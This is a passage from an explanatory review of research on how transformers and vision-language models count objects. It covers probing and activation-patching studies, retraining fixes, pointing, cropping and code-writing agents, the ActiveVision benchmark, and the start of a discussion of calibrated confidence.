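Suppose the vector has the value 1 for tokens we want to count and 0 for all others, and all the weights are equal. The output is then an average, which gives the proportion of marked tokens but not their total. It is 0.03 for 3 marked tokens in a sequence of 100, and also for 30 in a sequence of 1,000.

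*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analysed how a transformer, the type of network behind these models, could recover the total. If the transformer has information about position, it can work out the length of the sequence and multiply it by the item's share of the sequence, so a share of 0.03 in a sequence of length 1,000 gives 0.03 × 1,000 = 30.

Another method doesn't need the sequence length. The model gives weight only to the marked tokens, so each of c marked tokens gets weight 1/c. If one of them also carries a special tag, the tag comes through with strength 1/c, and a later part of the network has to convert 1/c into c. This gets harder as c grows, because neighboring values of 1/c get closer together. The values for 3 and 4 differ by 0.083, for 30 and 31 by 0.001, and for 300 and 301 by 0.00001. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the part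 that does the conversion must grow in proportion to the sequence length.

The number of different kinds of token also matters. With three kinds of fruit and three-dimensional vectors, a model can represent apples as (1, 0, 0), pears as (0, 1, 0) and plums as (0, 0, 1). Averaging ten tokens might give (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which the model can convert to five apples, three pears and two plums. With two-dimensional vectors, the three fruits have to share directions, so the pears and plums distort the count of apples. According to Yehudai and colleagues, this method works whenever the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are kinds of token. When there are at least twice as many kinds as dimensions, some sequences produce an error that grows with the square root of the sequence's length.

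Limited numerical precision also makes counting harder. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions about position information, repeating the last token of a sequence changes the final activations less and less as the sequence grows. At some length, rounding erases the difference, and the model has to give the same answer with or without the extra token. When they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 to count ones in long sequences, it answered "100" far more often than any other number.

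#### How much these limits explain

The proofs don't show that transformers can't count. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can in theory represent very complex counting rules, including any that compare polynomials of the counts. But a network that can represent a rule won't necessarily learn it.

Yehudai and colleagues' experiments suggest that learning is a large part of the problem. They trained small transformers on sequences of 50 tokens, and errors rose sharply as soon as the test sequences were longer than that. They also tested four open language models with two to four billion parameters. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 became very inaccurate as sequences grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included much more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, did far better, though they also made more errors on longer sequences.

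Yehudai and colleagues conclude that the remaining decline is inherent to the architecture. Results from four small models can't establish that, especially when the choice of training data made such a difference.

The averaging problem is also milder for pictures than for text. Qwen3-VL turns photographs of the same size into the same number of visual tokens, whatever they show, so a proportion carries the same information as a total. But the proportion of tokens that show apples measures how much of the picture the apples cover, not how many there are. For averaging to help, the model would first need something like one mark per apple, which again requires individuation.

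### Counting beyond the training range

The Go boards that Pang and colleagues used avoid this complication because each stone fills exactly one token. For their main experiment, they used 19 × 19 boards (361 points) and built a tiny vision-language model from scratch, which let them decide exactly what it learned.

They first taught the language half to count up to 99 occurrences of a particular character in strings of 361 characters. They then taught the whole model to count black stones in pictures, but only up to 49, while it kept practising on text up to 99. White stones served as distractors, and their number varied independently enough that the model couldn't judge the number of black stones from how full the board was.

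The model could therefore write every number up to 99 and had used all of them as answers to counting questions, but it had never seen a picture for which the right answer was 50 or more. It counted up to 49 stones correctly every time, and from 50 on its accuracy was 0%. Its accuracy on text stayed at 100% up to 99 but broke down at 100, so the model hadn't learned a general rule for text either.

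The wrong answers clustered at 49, the largest number the model had learned to give for a picture, and at small numbers such as 5 and 6. Estimates would have been spread around the true number. Sometimes the model gave no answer.

Pang and colleagues interpret this as a return to memorised answers, but the 5s and 6s might instead be the first digits of correct answers such as "53" or "64". The model wrote numbers one digit at a time, and in its training on pictures, an answer that began with 5 or 6 always ended there, so it might have stopped too early. Comparing each 5 or 6 with the true number would show whether this happened.

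#### The hidden number

Pang and colleagues next asked whether the vision encoder had lost track of the stones. They trained a probe to look at the vector for one point on the board and report 1 if there was a black stone there and 0 if there wasn't. Adding up its reports gives what they call the hidden number:

N_H = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

Here z₁ to z₃₆₁ are the vectors that the encoder produces for the 361 points, and f is the probe. The researchers compared the hidden number, N_H, with the true number, N_G, and with the model's answer, N_P. They call |N_H − N_G| the vision gap and |N_H − N_P| the language gap. For example, if a board has 75 black stones and the hidden number is 75, but the model answers 49, then the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26.

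The probe was trained only on boards with up to 49 black stones. The vision gap still stayed at practically zero up to 120 stones, while the language gap was zero up to 49 stones and then jumped.

#### Comparing and hiding stones

In another test, the model had to compare the number of black stones on a board with the number of characters in a list and decide whether they matched. It had been trained on this task with at most 49 stones. Its accuracy was above 70% for 50 to 99 stones but fell to chance (50%) for 100 to 120. So the model had some information about quantities that it could not name.

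The researchers also checked whether the answer depended on the tokens the probe had identified. They hid between one and five black stones by blocking attention to the stones' tokens. When they hid three stones, the model's answer fell by exactly three in almost every case, but when they hid five, it fell by exactly five only about three quarters of the time.

This is good evidence that the model used these tokens when it counted correctly. But the test covered only boards with up to 49 stones, so it doesn't show what happened to the same information on the boards where the model failed.

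#### Separate number systems

Pang and colleagues propose the "fractured magnitude hypothesis", that the model learned one system of numbers for pictures and a separate one for text. Under this hypothesis, the model could not connect a picture of 75 stones to the word for 75 without having seen examples.

They support this by identifying which attention heads (the attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer) the model needed for each task. In 73.58% of cases, the heads needed for counting stones and those needed for counting characters didn't overlap.

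That figure is weak evidence because the language half of the model had only two layers with two heads each. If each task needed just one of the four heads, chosen at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time.

The sudden failure at 50 also has a simpler explanation. During training, the answer to a question about a picture was never above 49, and the model may have learned that such answers are always below 50. It would then fail at 50 even if it had a single system of numbers.

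#### The same tests on Qwen3-VL

Pang and colleagues repeated parts of the study with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, using 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones. The model's accuracy on these boards was close to zero once there were fifteen stones, but the hidden number was off by less than 0.1 stones on average.

The researchers also trained probes on almost every layer of the language model. The probes were more than 99% accurate in the first 40 layers and slightly less accurate in the last 20 or so. When the model miscounted characters, it was usually off by one, while its errors in counting stones varied widely.

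Unlike the tiny model, Qwen3-VL wrote out its reasoning before answering, so some of its mistakes may have arisen in that text, for example if it listed a stone twice.

### Locating stones is not the same as counting them

The researchers calculated the hidden number outside the model. The probe checked each point separately for a stone, and ordinary code added up the results. This shows that the encoder registered where every stone was, but not that any part of the model had a total.

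GPT-6.1 listed all 173 shapes perfectly but gave wrong totals. We can't conclude from the list alone that the model had the right total and failed to express it.

The probes on later layers don't settle where the count goes wrong. A probe that learned to recognise totals from 0 to 49 would have no category for 75, so the probes that worked beyond the training range must have checked each point separately. Their success shows only that the stones' positions were still readable.

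The model might have matched boards to lists without counting anything. If both inputs had the same length, as the boards and strings did in the counting task, it could have compared proportions instead of totals. For example, if 75 of the 361 points hold black stones and 75 of the 361 characters are the target character, both averages are about 0.21. Attention is well suited to comparing averages. Using lists of different lengths would rule out this explanation.

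Pang and colleagues conclude that the model fails at "symbolic mapping", the step from a quantity to a number word. Their results rule out poor vision as the explanation for these boards, but they don't show whether the model formed a total and failed to name it or never formed one.

### Readable information and used information

Even if a probe can read a total directly, the model may not be using it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this in a model that counted perfectly.

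A vision transformer, a network like the encoder in a vision-language model, was trained to count one to ten small squares and rectangles. It had no language part and gave its answer from a summary token, which collects information from across the picture.

Huang and Chang used probes to find where the count was readable and activation patching to find where it affected the answer. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran the model on a picture of a square and a rectangle, then on the same picture without the rectangle. They then copied the square's activations from the first run into the second. If the answer changed from one to two, the copied activations must have influenced the count.

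When the researchers copied the square's activations from the middle layers, the answer changed to two, even though the square was identical in both pictures. Those activations evidently carried some information about the rest of the picture, but probes could not accurately decode the count from them.

The last layers showed the opposite pattern:

| Part of the model | Could a probe read the count? | Did copying change the answer? |
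|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object tokens, last layers | More than 90% accurate | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | About 90% accurate | No |
| Summary token, last layers | More than 90% accurate | Yes |

A likely reason is that attention had already passed the information from the object tokens to the summary token. By the last layers, the summary token no longer drew on the object tokens, so changing them had no effect, even though each contained a readable copy of the count. Huang and Chang call this explanation preliminary, and they checked the general pattern on 20 pairs of pictures.

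This small network shows that a highly accurate probe can be reading a leftover copy of the information, though we can't infer from it which activations matter in Qwen3-VL. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Reading the total from a single token

El-Shangiti and colleagues avoided the problem of adding up a probe's outputs by having their probes read the whole count from one vector, the activations of the last text token before the answer. This works only if the model has already combined information from across the picture in that vector.

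The tests covered two sizes of InternVL2 and two of Qwen3-VL, with one to eight billion parameters. The pictures showed one to nine shapes on a white background. Except for the simplest kind, which placed the numbers along a single line, the probes generally scored above 80 out of 100 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On Qwen3-VL-8B, they were almost perfect.

The probes could decode the true count from earlier layers, but the model's eventual answer mainly from layers near the end. This would fit a model that first forms the right number and then changes or loses it.

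However, all the shapes were about the same size and didn't overlap, so the coloured area increased steadily with the number of shapes. A probe might read that area instead of a count. Fu and colleagues controlled for area and could still read the number, but they did so in the vision encoder, which is a different part of the model.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also compared which directions in the activations their two probes gave weight to. A direction is a combination of the numbers in the activation vector. They scored the similarity of these directions from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The more flexible probes scored close to 0, which they see as evidence that the true count and the model's answer are misaligned.

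A low score could also arise by chance. On some sets of pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B was right more than 90% of the time, so the two probes learned from nearly the same labels. If the same information is available in many directions, the probes can still find different ones. Comparing two probes trained on identical labels from different random starting points would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

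#### Pushing the model towards the right number

To test whether these directions affect the answer, the researchers changed the activations of InternVL2-1B, the smallest model. With x as the original activations, they used

new activations = x + α × size(x) × (w_true − w_answer) / ‖w_true − w_answer‖

Here w_true is the probe's direction for the right number, w_answer is its direction for the number the model first gave, and size(x) is the typical size of the values in x. The constant α sets the strength of the push.

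Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on pictures with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two other sets. Pushes in random directions didn't help and often lowered accuracy. Pushes in the right direction also lowered it when they were too strong.

The experiment shows that the probe's directions can influence the answer, but not that the model already had the right number, because the researchers used the true answer to choose the direction. A push towards 7 could make the model output "7" whether or not it had detected seven shapes. Pushing the model towards wrong numbers would be a useful comparison. If that worked equally well, the directions would control the model's output but reveal little about what it had counted.

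#### Asking again

The practical version uses a probe to estimate whether the model's answer is wrong, without using the true answer for that picture. If the probe predicts an error, the researchers repeat the question with the earlier answer and tell the model, "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:".

The largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B on pictures with mixed colours and shapes. But in that case, asking again about every picture, without a probe, worked slightly better. The last two rows of the table are averages of the four models' results.

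| | First answer | Ask again every time | Ask again if the probe predicts an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B, mixed colours and shapes | 34.6% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| All four sets of generated pictures | 54.1% | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| CountBench | 61.1% | 67.9% | 67.5% |

When the researchers asked InternVL2-4B again about the same number of randomly chosen pictures, it still reached 45.7%. So about 11 of the 15.6 points came from asking again, and only the other 4 or 5 came from the probe's choice of pictures.

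On the generated pictures, the probe's advantage comes mostly from InternVL2-1B, which often changed right answers to wrong ones when the researchers repeated every question. For the other three models, repeating only selected questions raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points, compared with 4.3 for repeating all of them. The selective method still saves time because it repeats fewer questions.

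The second answers also give a reason to doubt that the right count was always available. On the mixed pictures, InternVL2-4B corrected only about a quarter of the errors that the probe had caught. If the right number had been ready and merely misreported, one might expect a second attempt to bring it out more often. (Whether a model's own stated confidence can reveal such errors is a separate question.)

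### Retraining the last step

In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) argue that the model's final activations contain the right number, but the output layer translates them wrongly. The output layer is the last part of a language model, and it converts the final activations into a probability for each text token.

In one study, researchers showed models images of one to nine simple shapes on a black background. For LLaVA-OneVision, a probe read the count almost perfectly from the last token's final activations. The model's own output layer, using the same activations, was about 30 points less accurate. The other models they probed behaved similarly.

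The probe's score may be too high. The 17,496 pictures show only 729 arrangements, each drawn in 24 combinations of shape and colour. Unless the researchers kept all versions of an arrangement together when they split the pictures into training and test sets, the probe could have matched test pictures to arrangements it was trained on.

*Counting Circuits* objects more generally that, on pictures this simple, a probe can be more than 99% accurate before the language model has processed anything. High probe accuracy in the last layer is therefore weak evidence about what the language model has computed. Alghisi and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since they could already read the answer from the vision encoder.

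Retraining gives stronger evidence. Alghisi and colleagues retrained only the models' output layer on counting. The test pictures used different objects and positions from the training pictures, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising.

| Model | Generated pictures, before | Generated pictures, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
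| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7% | 66.6% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5% | 81.1% | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9% | 89.3% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7% | 80.1% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Average | 61.0% | 78.1% | 57.8% | 62.2% |

InternVL3 gained the most, at 21 points. The retraining changed only the output layer, so the final activations must already have contained useful information that the original output layer didn't turn into correct answers.

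But the retrained models still got more than a fifth of the generated pictures wrong. The output layer is linear, like the probe, and received the same activations. If the activations had contained the exact count in a form that carried over to new objects, the retrained layer should have come much closer to the probe's nearly perfect score.

The gain on photographs was also much smaller, 4.5 points on average, even though the researchers trained the layer on photographs for that test. Some biases survived the retraining. For example, the models still counted nine objects more accurately than seven or eight, apparently because they had to choose from a list of answers that ended at nine. Alghisi and colleagues acknowledge that such biases must lie deeper in the model.

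### Following the number through the layers

*Counting Circuits* used activation patching to trace the count through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers made 100 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of dots, such as three and five. They ran the model on one picture while copying in activations from the other, one layer and one group of tokens at a time. They recorded how often the answer switched to the number in the other picture.

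In the first 14 of the model's 28 layers, the answer depended mainly on the visual tokens. From layer 15, their influence fell sharply, and the answer came to depend mainly on the last token of the prompt, whose influence peaked at layer 23. The researchers conclude that layers 15 to 22 move the visual information to that last token, where the model produces its answer.

They also applied the output layer early, to see which word the model would have written if it had stopped at a given layer. The right number appeared among the ten most likely words somewhere between layers 19 and 26, and was the most likely word by layers 27 and 28.

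Of the model's 784 attention heads, 43 had a clear effect on the count. Some of those in layers 18 to 24 attended to the dots and produced output related to number words. Others, in later layers, attended little to the picture and combined information from earlier heads. The output of one late head included words such as "unnecessary" for a single dot and Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" for larger numbers.

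This is better evidence about how the model counts than a probe could give, because changing the activations changed the answer. But an answer that switches from three to five is a sign that the counting process is working, so to find the source of the errors, researchers would have to use the same method to trace pictures that the model miscounts.

#### A repair aimed at these layers

The researchers then trained the model on 8,000 pictures of dots and coloured polygons, encouraging certain layers to attend to the objects and making the attention of the important heads more selective. They tested the trained model on realistic AI-generated pictures and on PixMo-Count, a set of photographs.

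| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Generated realistic pictures | PixMo-Count |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.5% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary training on dots and polygons | 79.8% | 61.7% |
| With guided attention as well | 82.3% | 63.3% |
| With guided attention and more selective heads | 84.8% | 64.2% |

The full method raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 points over the two sets. Ordinary training alone accounts for 4.6 of these, so only the other 3.8 are evidence that the researchers had found the right layers and heads. That evidence is indirect, because better attention to the objects could improve counting wherever the original fault was.

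The model also improved by an average of 1.5 points on three broader tests, including one on mathematics with pictures. The researchers found that counting shares more than a third of its most important heads with tasks that need reasoning. The same kind of training on recognising colours and shapes brought no such benefit.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

The studies agree most clearly that the vision encoder isn't the main obstacle on simple pictures. Pang and colleagues could locate nearly every stone in the encoder's output, and Alghisi and colleagues could read the count from it. *GeoScope* (2026), which reviews this research, also cites Fu and colleagues' finding that differences in how well models count follow differences in their language models.

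*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models that count repeated tokens in text. So at least part of the difficulty probably doesn't come from vision.

Studies disagree mainly about whether the model still has the exact number at the end of its processing. Pang and colleagues and Alghisi and colleagues think it does, but that it fails to put the number into words. The evidence in *Counting Circuits* is less clear. Its two-dimensional plot of activations for pictures of dots showed separate groups for one to four dots, but overlapping groups for larger numbers. Such a plot can hide differences that exist in thousands of dimensions, so the overlap doesn't prove that the exact number was missing.

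The same researchers asked the model whether a picture contained K objects, for every K from 0 to 100. When there were only a few clearly visible objects, it said yes to a narrow range of numbers. In crowded scenes, the range was much wider and the answers were less consistent. This looks more like a rough estimate than an exact total that the model names incorrectly, since a model with that problem might accept just one wrong number.

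Researchers also disagree about how models form a total. According to *Counting Circuits*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues found in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) that models accumulate count information from token to token and layer to layer. If this works something like a running total, errors could build up gradually, with no single faulty stage to repair. The serial-processing and binding accounts also place the difficulty before the final step, in keeping track of the separate objects.

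The results of the repairs fit this view better than the idea of a single fault at the end of the model. Retraining the output layer, guiding attention and asking again all raised accuracy, but none came close to making the models reliable on photographs. Some of the improvement may come from extra training on counting, regardless of which part of the model the researchers trained.

Pang and colleagues argue that more data alone won't solve the problem. Their experiments can't support that conclusion, because the researchers tested only one tiny model and one large one, and didn't vary the amount of data. Gemini 3.7 Flash's results with up to 150 dots show that much better counting is possible, although Google hasn't explained how it achieved them.

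The count may also go wrong in different places for different pictures. These studies mostly used separate, clearly visible shapes, which are easy for a vision encoder to register individually. When shapes touch or overlap heavily, the encoder may not separate them, and then the later layers never have the correct count.

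## Do longer reasoning, pointing and image tools fix counting?

People who use a commercial model can't retrain its layers, but they can ask it to list the objects before giving a total, mark where each object is, enlarge parts of the picture, or write a program to do the counting. Each method helps some models with some pictures, but none has made counting reliable on difficult pictures.

### Writing out the items

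A model can keep a tally in its chain of thought by describing and numbering each object, though this works less well when the objects look alike.

Jia and colleagues compared this method with several image tools. Nine models first gave only a number, then counted the same pictures again while writing out their reasoning. They also counted with numbered tags, and with a full set of tools that added cropping, a coordinate grid and an eraser for greying out counted objects. There were three sets of pictures (plain dots, photographs of 2 to 10 objects, and photographs of 8 to 80), which makes 27 comparisons for each method. In this table, a change is clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero:

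| Method | Clear gain | Clear loss | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| Numbered tags | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| Full set of tools | 3 | 4 | 20 |

Chance alone would produce one or two clear changes in each row. Each set had only 50 to 100 pictures, so the experiment could also have missed moderate gains.

The effect of written reasoning varied widely. It raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 23% to 41% on the crowded photographs, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 52% to 22% on the dots. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores didn't change. It typically used about 480 hidden reasoning tokens even when it answered with only a number, so the request for written reasoning may have added little.

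Users can also turn up a model's reasoning effort. On Roboflow's photographs, this helped Claude Fable 5.2 but made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra. More reasoning isn't always better, since accuracy on altered animals and logos fell again in the longest chains of thought.

### Pointing before counting

Positions can distinguish objects that fit the same description. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Molmo models, which list each object's coordinates before giving a total. The project also produced PixMo-Count, a set of human-checked photographs that many researchers now use to test counting.

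*Molmo2* (2026) describes a newer family of models trained more on pointing. It reports particularly good counting on PixMo-Count and the top score on Point-Bench, a test of pointing. Larger models don't necessarily score higher. On the counting part of Point-Bench, the original Molmo scored 58.7 with 7 billion parameters and 54.6 with 72 billion.

*Getting to the Point* (Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pointing itself helps by training two versions of each of four small open models on the same pictures. One version learned to give the number directly, and the other learned to point first. The training pictures showed one to nine shapes, and the test pictures showed 10 to 18. The last column is based on an ordinary code count of the model's points, not the total the model wrote.

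| Model | Untrained, direct | Untrained, pointing | Trained, direct | Trained, pointing | Trained, code counts the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21% | 3% | 31% | 19% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23% | 14% | 32% | 46% | 95% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 19% | 9% | 30% | 72% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 47% | 24% | 46% | 97% | 98% |

Before this training, asking for points made every model less accurate, so a user can't assume the method will work with every model. After training, the points were usually right, but three of the four models often wrote a total that didn't match them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's total matched its number of points only 49% of the time. GPT-6.1 also made perfect lists of shapes and then gave totals that didn't match them.

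Alghisi and colleagues ran two further experiments to see why pointing helps. In the first, they trained the models to write an "X" for each object instead of its coordinates. Accuracy on 10 to 18 shapes fell by at least 60 points for every model. This is consistent with coordinates helping the model track which objects it has already marked, since a row of identical Xs doesn't record that.

In the second experiment, the trained models received the correct coordinates, but a black rectangle replaced the picture. Accuracy on one to nine shapes changed by less than two points. The models evidently worked out the total from the text alone, so their total would leave out any object they had failed to point to.

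Pointing helped much less with real objects. The researchers trained the same four models on photographs of up to ten objects on tables and floors, then tested them on photographs with 11 to 20. Counting the points with code gave the right number for 16% to 34% of the photographs, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 19% for the versions trained to answer directly. Some of the objects were stacked or partly hidden, and coordinates can help a model keep track of objects only after it has told them apart.

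#### Pointing with commercial models

Pointing accuracy seems to matter for commercial models too. Jia and colleagues report that on a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel picture, Gemini 3.7 Flash typically placed its tags within 2 pixels of an object's recorded position, while GPT-5 mini missed by about 40. Tagging cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy at counting dots from 48% to 18%.

The researchers also secretly deleted one tag while a model was working. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the object again in 84% of runs and GPT-5 mini in 33%. This is good evidence that Gemini was using the tags to keep track, rather than choosing a number first and drawing that many tags.

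In crowded photographs, models that could point well made errors mostly by missing objects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects and tagged only about 4 twice. It added tags after seeing the first batch in only 17% of runs. When the researchers removed the instruction to check for missing tags, its accuracy rose from 40% to 46%, because the instruction had often led it to give a higher count without tagging more objects.

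Rasheed and colleagues had better results with GPT-6 Astra, which counted more accurately when it used tools to point to the objects first. On the tasks where tools helped, they raised the cost by 4% to 20%. More reasoning could multiply the cost by as much as 13, sometimes for a small gain.

### Cropping and zooming

To zoom in, a model specifies a rectangle, and software cuts out that part of the picture and enlarges it. The encoder then turns the enlarged piece into new visual tokens. A lentil 10 pixels across covers about a tenth of a Qwen3-VL token, but when enlarged fourfold, to 40 pixels across, it covers about one and a half tokens.

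The difficulty is combining the results from separate parts of an image. Jia and colleagues tested this with a program that split each picture into four overlapping parts, had the model point to the objects in each part, and removed points that appeared twice. This method worked well for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on sparse dots, but on the crowded photographs the model's accuracy was 3%, compared with 23% when it just gave a number.

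Objects on the border between two parts often entered the count twice, and the model marked objects that weren't there in parts that were empty. On photographs with an average of six objects, the average answer was 9.9. (Guo and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models to count the left and right halves separately.)

Letting the model choose its own crops avoids the fixed borders, but it made little difference in these tests. It didn't help o3 count eight overlapping shapes either.

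A model that inspects a picture more often isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models code and image tools for 161 questions about scientific images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored 60% to GPT-6.1 Sol's 59%. The test covers scientific interpretation in general, so it is only indirect evidence about counting.

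### ActiveVision

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a test made of pictures that people have to look at repeatedly. It has 85 pictures, five for each of 17 tasks. A program first drew each picture as a simple diagram with a known answer. OpenAI's image generator, GPT-image-2, then redrew the diagram to look like a photograph. For example, a tangle of curves became ropes on driftwood, and a map of irregular regions became fields seen from the air.

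Eight of the tasks involve counting, and others involve following a path or spotting differences between two panels. For each counting task, the table shows how many of the five pictures GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got right at their highest reasoning effort and without tools, alongside the average for three people.

| What to count | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosed areas in a network of lines | 0 | 0 | 5 |
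| Separate groups of linked dots | 0 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Separate regions of colour | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapes that appear only once | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Closed loops in a tangle | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Copies of a dot pattern | 3 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Copies of an outline | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Copies of a curved stroke | 1 | 1 | 4.7 |
| **Total out of 40** | **8** | **4** | **37.7** |

Across all 17 tasks, the three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 9 of 85 right (10.6%), and got none right on 11 of the tasks. The other models scored between 2.4% and 8.2%, including 3.5% for Claude Fable 5.

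Longer reasoning helped very little. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from the lowest setting to the highest multiplied the cost almost a hundredfold and raised its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two right answers to nine. At the lowest setting, it also got two right when the researchers left out the picture. Spending 31 times as much on Fable 5 brought no improvement.

On the counting tasks, the models tended to undercount, and by more when there were more objects. Zhang and colleagues compare this to glancing at a picture instead of scanning it. But a model would also undercount if it scanned the whole picture and merged neighbouring regions, or if it defaulted to small, familiar numbers.

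The test's five pictures per task are too few to measure performance on any one task, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time would score zero out of five about a third of the time. The overall result is more secure, because the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's score runs from about 6% to 19%, far below the human scores.

The pictures are also synthetic, and an image generator could have added or removed something that changed the answer. People matched 96% of the recorded answers, which suggests that this rarely happened.

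### Writing code to count

A model can write a program to find the objects instead of looking for them itself. The program might select all the pixels of a certain colour, group those that touch, and report the number of groups. Zhang and colleagues tested this with coding agents, which are models that can run programs, inspect the results and try again.

| | Accuracy | Minutes per picture | Cost per picture |
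|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 50.6% | 13.9 | $7.63 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 37.6% | 12.5 | $2.74 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 24.7% | 14.7 | $4.23 |
| People, without tools | 96.1% | 0.6 | – |

Code helped far more than extra reasoning did, raising Fable 5 from 3 right answers to 43. The agents did best on tasks such as matching outlines, where a program can cut out a template and compare it with the rest of the picture. They did worse at following paths, and none counted the loops correctly in any of the five tangles.

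One of Codex's mistakes shows how the method can go wrong. The picture showed a network of beads joined by strands on a background of cobblestones, and the task was to count the enclosed areas. For a network that is all in one piece, Euler's formula gives

enclosed areas = strands − beads + 1

A square made of four beads and four strands, for example, encloses 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 area. Codex wrote a program to separate the network from the background by colour. The result, called a mask, was faulty because the program did not distinguish parts of the network from the cobblestones.

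| | Strands | Beads | Enclosed areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the faulty mask | 67 | 56 | 67 − 56 + 1 = 12 |
| In the picture | 77 | 68 | 77 − 68 + 1 = 10 |

The formula was right, but the counts used in it were wrong. The program missed ten strands, which lowered the answer by ten, and twelve beads, which raised it by twelve. These errors almost cancelled out, so the answer was off by only two even though the program had missed 22 parts. If it had found two more beads, the answer would have been correct by luck.

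An agent could catch such a mistake by comparing the mask with the picture, but that again requires accurate vision. In a maze task, a program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path and drew a route through it. The Claude Code agent looked at the drawing, concluded that the route never crossed a hedge, and gave the wrong answer.

### Why the same model can do so well and so badly

The best models count about 90% of everyday photographs correctly, while the best score on ActiveVision without tools is 10.6%. Part of the explanation is that more than half of ActiveVision's tasks aren't in the counting group. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that the type of picture makes an enormous difference even when the model and the basic task stay the same:

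| Pictures | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain dots, up to 60 | 96% |
| PixMo-Count photographs, 2 to 10 objects | 92% |
| Roboflow's everyday photographs | 72% |
| Crowded photographs, 8 to 80 objects | 51% |
| ActiveVision's eight counting tasks | 10% |

The model used low reasoning effort for the first four rows and high effort for the last, so a lack of effort can't explain the drop. Large numbers can't be the main reason either, because the model could count dozens of dots.

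A more likely reason is the work needed to decide what counts as one item. A capsule in a blister pack is a separate, familiar object. Identifying a single loop in a tangle of ropes requires following the rope all the way round, and an outline counts only if it matches the template. With ropes and outlines, the model has to trace or compare before it can count, and mistakes in those steps make the total wrong.

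The scores also come from different generations of models. The 90% figures are from models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, which came out months after the ActiveVision study. On Roboflow's photographs, Gemini 4 Neon scored about 21 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This improvement is large, but it is only about a third of the 62-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on those photographs and on ActiveVision's counting tasks.

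Newer models may also have improved on ActiveVision, but the published results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2. In visual logic tests by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 81.1, about 20 points more than Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their 55 benchmarks didn't include ActiveVision.

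## Can a model tell when it has miscounted?

Many models are almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. A shopkeeper who counts stock from photographs could use a model that gets one photograph in ten wrong if its confidence dropped noticeably for that photograph, because the shopkeeper could then check that count and accept the other nine.

### What good confidence looks like

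A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 counts at 90% confidence, about 90 of them should be right. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident.

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

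Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total number. Suppose a model gives 100 counts at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives 50 counts at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the error is (100/150) × 0.10, or about 0.07.

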